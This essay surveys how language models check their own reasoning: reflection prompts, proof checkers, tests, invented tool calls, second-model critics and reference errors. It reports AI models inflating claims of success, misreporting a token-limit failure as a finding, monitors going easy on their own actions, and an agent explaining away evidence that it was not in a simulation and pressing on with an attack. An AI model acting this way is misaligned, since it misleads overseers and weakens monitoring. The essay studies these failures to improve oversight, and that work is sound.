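Suppose a model gets 80 percent of its answers right, and when it reviews them, it fixes 20 percent of its mistakes and spoils 10 percent of its right answers. Its accuracy falls to 76 percent. If someone tells it which answers are wrong, so that it revises only those, its accuracy rises to 84 percent. Review also becomes harder to justify as models improve. For review to raise accuracy, a model that is 80 percent accurate has to fix mistakes at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right answers, and a model that is 95 percent accurate has to fix them at more than 19 times that rate.

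Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning are much better at correcting themselves when the mistake is a wrong step. The two strongest models that von Recum and colleagues tested solved almost every problem even after five wrong steps. But models recovered poorly when their reasoning had started on the wrong question, and Mythos 5 kept its false picture of the internet for most of a very long run. The 2023 result is therefore out of date for wrong steps, but it still describes fairly well how models handle false framings.

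Prompts that ask for reflection can do harm in small models. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) tested two such prompts on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One told the model to verify each step before going on, and the other told it to criticise its finished reasoning and correct any errors. In a third condition, the model received a document with the relevant facts. Other models then scored each reasoning step as right (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and Advani averaged the scores for each chain of reasoning.

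The two reflection prompts lowered the scores in 78 percent of comparisons. The average drop was small, about 0.15 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a chain written with one of these prompts would score higher than a chain written without it 46 percent of the time. Documents raised the scores by 0.41 standard deviations on average. They helped most on questions that combine several facts and made almost no difference on science questions. However, Advani supplied ideal documents, and a real search would often return worse ones.

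Advani suggests that small models write text that looks like reflection and introduce new errors as they do so. The analysis of error types doesn't show whether this is true. Under self-criticism, a smaller share of errors were calculation errors and a larger share were invented facts, but the same shift occurred when the models were given documents, which improved their reasoning. Advani also warns that the result may not apply to larger models.

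### Judging one's own work

A different problem with larger models is that they tend to favor their own writing. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were no less biased toward their own work, and sometimes more.

That bias matters because the work often still needs improvement, and a model that overrates it may stop revising too soon. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

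The bias also affects judgements of risk. *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves* describes experiments in which models often rated an action as less risky when they had just taken it than when they saw the same action in a neutral setting. The effect was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. This is a serious weakness in any system that asks an agent to approve its own next action.

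### Proof checkers

Outside checks differ in how much they depend on the model's interpretation. Proof checkers, program tests and measurements depend on it least. With documents and tool outputs, the model still has to interpret what it reads. A second model can read the evidence afresh, but it may share the first model's misconceptions, especially if it is a copy of the same model with the same training.

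A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. In Lean, a proof checker that AI developers now often use, someone writes the theorem and its definitions in a formal language and the model supplies the proof. Lean rejects the proof if even one step in a thousand is invalid, however confident the model is. An error like that can pass unnoticed in an ordinary chain of thought.

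Formal proof checking has made very long AI-written arguments trustworthy. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, cite AI solutions, both with formal proofs, to two famous problems, one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and one on percolation, the study of how connected paths form in random networks. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Anthropic's new model produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

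A proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement expresses what people meant. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 when the numbers are natural numbers, because those include no negatives. A proof about a formula with that subtraction can therefore be valid but concern a different formula from the one the mathematician had in mind. A definition can also be so strict that nothing satisfies it. Any claim about everything that meets the definition is then vacuously true and easy to prove.

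So people still have to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between elementary particles, is an example, because part of the problem is to define such a theory in exact mathematical terms. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. Lean could check the logic without them, but people who knew the physics had to judge whether the definitions were right.

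### Tests and measurements

Few questions about the world have a formal proof. For software, the nearest equivalent is a test, which runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Many of the software agents that Rahman and colleagues studied recovered because a test failed, including agents that had overlooked their own mistakes.

A test covers only what its author thought of. If a model mistakes last year's price list for the current one and writes its own tests from that list, its program will pass them all. A right result can also come from bad reasoning. In Advani's example, a model has to find 15 percent of 80. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 and writes that the product is 12, which is the right answer only because the two mistakes cancel. With the same multiplier and correct arithmetic, it would say that 15 percent of 200 is 40 instead of 30. In Advani's study,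 the judges scored the reasoning as flawed for 50 to 69 percent of the right answers, depending on the model. *PHYRD* (2026), a collection of 106 theoretical physics problems, argues that in research, too, code that runs and numbers that agree are not enough to show that a derivation is valid.

Measurements can correct an agent's account of its own success because they don't depend on what the agent writes in its report. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique that would match one from a recent paper by human researchers. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 percent of that technique's improvement. According to the article's subtitle, AI cannot yet automate such research "but it will claim otherwise".

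### Documents and tool outputs

Most outside evidence reaches a model as text or images that it has to interpret. A search can supply a missing fact, but the model must still judge whether it applies to the problem. Chandra and colleagues tested agents on 50 unpublished physics problems, with and without web access. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and copied its starting data, although the question specified different data. It did not make this mistake without web access. On another, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied formulas from a paper about a five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional one.

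Web access made little difference overall. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with it and 46 without, Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way, and GLM 5.3 solved 21 with it and 26 without. Most of GLM's loss came from a set of linked problems in which an early sign error carried over into later answers. Each agent made only one attempt per condition, so small differences may be due to chance. These models had also memorised much of the physics literature, and a search would probably matter more for new or private facts.

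A model may also invent the evidence. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) investigated whether training for stronger reasoning makes this more common. They chose 296 tools and wrote requests that nobody could fulfil without the right tool, such as a question about the current time in a village. The model had no tools in one test and only an irrelevant one in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the model should have said that the necessary tool was missing. Another model judged whether the answer invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

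| Model | Invented a tool when it had none | Invented or misused a tool when it had an irrelevant one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained to use tools without thinking first | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained to think, then use tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
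| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Training Qwen2.5-7B to think before using tools raised its score on tool tasks from 0.22 to 0.45, but also made it invent tools nearly all the time. Separately, reinforcement learning on school mathematics also made invented tools more common, even though that training involved no tools, so the model had not simply learned to call a tool whenever it could. Its ability to follow ordinary instructions hardly changed.

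Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step, rather than reinforcement learning in general, is most closely linked to the increase. The comparison between the second and third rows supports this, since the data and the reward were the same. But the version that did not think also learned much less, scoring only 0.28, so it may have invented fewer tools partly because the training had changed it less. Switching thinking on also had only a small effect in the first test, a difference of about four of the 296 requests for Qwen3-8B. In the second test, the prompt told the reasoning models to think and then call functions, which may have made them more likely to call one.

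When the model trained to think and then use tools was explicitly told to use only the tools provided, its rate of invented tools fell only from 90.2 to 87.5 percent. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses taught it to admit when a tool was missing and to use the tool properly when it was there. This lowered the rate to 55.8 percent, but the score on tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental. That seems too strong after two attempted fixes, particularly since the Qwen3 models could reason and rarely invented a tool when they had none.

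An invented tool result is especially dangerous in a long task because it looks like outside evidence in the model's context. Developers can prevent some of the damage by letting only the surrounding software write tool results, in a form the model cannot imitate.

### Rewarding a model for using what it saw

A model can also misdescribe evidence it has been given, as when the model in the study by Luo and colleagues wrote that someone had plugged in a hairdryer. The study compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on ten sets of questions about videos. Reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on eight of the ten. Reasoning tended to lower accuracy on quick judgements, such as whether the scene had changed, and to improve it on tasks like counting movements. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did better with reasoning on seven of the ten.

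Luo and colleagues explain the failures in Bayesian terms. In simplified form, the probability of the model's next word depends on two scores:

P(next word) ∝ exp(score from the text so far + score from the video)

Adding scores inside the exponential multiplies their effects, so the text acts like a prior and the video like a likelihood. Suppose the text so far makes "plugged in" three times as probable as "not plugged in", and the video multiplies those odds by 1/6. The odds become 3 × 1/6 = 0.5, a probability of 33 percent. If the video's score is halved, its factor becomes 1/√6, or about 0.41, and the odds rise to 1.22, a probability of 55 percent. The model will then probably write that the person plugged in the device, and that sentence will influence everything after it.

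Luo and colleagues argue that the video loses influence because the model pays more and more attention to its own text as it writes. The accuracy results fit this explanation but don't test it directly. Accuracy improved considerably when they took a majority vote over 20 chains of reasoning, so many of the errors must have varied from one attempt to the next. They also write that a model can almost never recover from an invented detail, which is too pessimistic for reasoning models in general.

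Their remedy is to reward the model for citing what is in the video. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, first watched each training video and listed the details that mattered for the question. The smaller model then wrote eight answers, and a language model judged whether the reasoning in each one referred to those details. An answer that did so earned a bonus of 0.3, but only if it was also correct. The training method compares each reward with the average of its group:

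advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose that, of eight answers, two are correct and cite the evidence, two are correct without citing it, and four are wrong. Ignoring smaller rewards for format and length, their rewards are 1.3, 1 and 0, and their advantages are about 1.24, 0.73 and −0.98. Training therefore favours answers grounded in the evidence over lucky guesses. If all eight answers were correct, the model would learn nothing from a reward for accuracy alone, but the 0.3 bonus would still favour those that cite the evidence.

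How large the gains look depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Average gain over ten tests |
|---|---|
| Original model, reasoning step by step | 4.0 points |
| Original model, answering directly | 1.7 points |
| Video-R1, trained on much of the same data without this reward | 3.4 points |

The original model had received none of the extra training, so the last row is the best estimate of what the reward contributed. About four fifths of that gain came from two tests designed to catch invented details, where a reward for grounding should help. The two models scored nearly the same on most of the other tests. General descriptions of the videos worked almost as well as details specific to the question, scoring 0.4 points lower on average. Showing the trained model 32 frames of each video instead of 8 added 3.5 points.

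The reward measures agreement with another model's description of the video, and that description can be wrong. Luo and colleagues tried to limit such errors with careful prompts, but the smaller model would still get a bonus for repeating a detail that the larger model hallucinated.

### A second model or a fresh copy

A second model can be an excellent critic. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of academic articles were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could devise. A critic that did not write the article also has no earlier claims to stay consistent with. Combining evidence from two models helped Tan and colleagues' probes find errors that a single model makes repeatedly.

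The value of a second model's agreement depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. Suppose the first model is right 80 percent of the time, and the second answers the same question separately. When the first is right, the second agrees 80 percent of the time. If the second repeats the first's errors only 10 percent of the time, agreement has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the probability of a right answer from 80 to 97 percent. If it repeats them half the time, the ratio is 1.6 and the probability reaches only 86 percent.

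Shared errors seem to be common. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* looked at tasks that require agents to apply company policies. When two models from different laboratories both failed a task, they had at least one identical error 71 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 30 percent. One shared error is enough to count, so the figure doesn't measure how often whole answers match. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses.

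A judge that can't do the work itself will miss some faults. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake 3D design by GPT-5.5 that looks fine as a picture. To catch it, a judge has to open the project file and inspect the shapes, which a model that can't reliably use the software won't do. The same page notes that OpenAI's automated grader for professional work agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another. That is a respectable result, but OpenAI does not consider the grader a full replacement for experts.

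A fresh copy of the same model is easier to arrange and can be a useful check. Separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence that the original had explained away, because the mistake came from the original's context, which the copies did not have. When a mistake comes from training, as with Gemini 3's trouble with dates, a copy will probably repeat it. A copy may also approve of the original's work because it shares the original's taste, even if it isn't told who the author was.

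### When the model explains the evidence away

None of these checks helps if the model draws the wrong lesson from the result. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. As of July, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that the models learned from experience.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra gave other models too few tokens in a pilot experiment, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22 percent figure was accurate, but weak models and a token limit that is too low can both cause missing answers, so the failures alone could not show which explanation was right.

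A rerun with a higher token limit could help show whether a model lacked the ability or ran out of tokens. Suppose a model that lacks the ability would succeed on 10 percent of reruns, and one that had run out of tokens would succeed on 90 percent. Three independent successes would then favour the second explanation by 9³, or 729 to 1. GPT-6 Astra could have collected this evidence, but it had already found an interpretation that fitted what it had seen.

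A reasoner can also protect a belief by deciding what the belief predicts only after seeing the result. Suppose an agent thinks it is in a simulation and is about to inspect a website's security certificate. Before looking, it might commit to a 10 percent chance of finding a genuine certificate in a simulation and a 90 percent chance on the real internet. Finding a genuine certificate would then count 9 to 1 against the simulation. If the agent looks first, it can decide that a good simulation would also have genuine certificates 90 percent of the time, so finding one would no longer be evidence either way.

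If an agent assumes that a simulation would show a genuine certificate 90 percent of the time, just as the real internet does, it can no longer treat a suspicious certificate as a sign of a simulation. The probabilities of the two outcomes have to add up to 1, so a suspicious certificate would appear 10 percent of the time in either case. Mythos 5 counted opposite observations as evidence of a simulation. Early on, it cited unfamiliar certificate issuers, and later it cited realistic websites, which it took as evidence of an elaborate simulation.

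### Rules for people who run agents

These failures suggest four rules, though the experimental support for them is uneven.

An agent should decide in advance what would refute its working assumption. For example, before acting on the belief that a system is simulated, it could write down which observation would make it stop, and the surrounding software could enforce that rule. The argument for deciding in advance is strong, but the experimental support is indirect. In Jhaveri and colleagues' number puzzles, models found more of the hidden rules when prompted to test the opposite of what they had just tried. That prompt changed which evidence the models looked for, but it did not commit them in advance to an interpretation of that evidence.

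The best-supported rule is that a person or model other than the agent should judge the evidence, without reading the agent's account of it. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 read the evidence far more accurately than the original did, and a monitor flagged many more of the model's actions once Anthropic had removed the reasoning. The experiments on self-attribution also support this rule. A second verdict that considers the agent's account is useful too, because the account sometimes reveals harm that the record alone does not.

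After a long run, an agent should restart from facts instead of from a summary of its conclusions. In a summary, a guess can look the same as an observation, and the agent then builds on it. A better handover would include the original tool outputs and their sources, and label any guesses. The evidence for this is mixed. Shorter context windows helped with a simple running total, and the contents of a summary clearly affected what Mythos 5 would admit, but adding facts about the real developer did not stop its attack. The handover should also list known mistakes that still need repair, since agents did worse in the study by Pakhomov and colleagues when such mistakes were deleted from the history.

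Developers must let the agent abandon the task. Anthropic's replays and its training comparison both support this directly, as models with an acceptable way to stop had less need for a convenient story. However, a model may then give up too soon. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected two of Chandra and colleagues' problems as impossible. The training that made Yin and colleagues' model more honest about missing tools also made it worse at using the tools it had. When an agent tries to quit, a developer could ask it to name the obstacle and then check whether the obstacle is real.

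### When the reference answer is wrong

When a model contradicts outside evidence, the evidence can be wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong. They then consulted the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the corrections, all of these answers were right. They also found that two questions did not fully specify their conventions, so they adjusted the marking to accept the different choices the agents had made.

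Faulty references are not rare. In October 2026, Epoch AI published its reviews of eight sets of test questions for AI models. One passed, three had flaws, and four came with too little information to judge (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

As a model improves, its disagreements with the reference answers become more likely to mean that the reference is wrong. Suppose the model is right 98 percent of the time, the reference is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the model is right in 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9 percent of cases, and only the reference is right in 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9 percent. Both are wrong in another 0.1 percent, and we assume their answers differ in those cases. The model is therefore right in about 71 percent of disagreements. Training it to match the reference whenever the two disagree would mostly teach it errors.

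This doesn't justify trusting a confident model over its evidence in general. Hunter also had some reason to doubt the radio station. But the experts accepted Astra's answers because they rechecked their own solutions and found specific errors. Hunter could have looked for similar confirmation by measuring the depth of the water.
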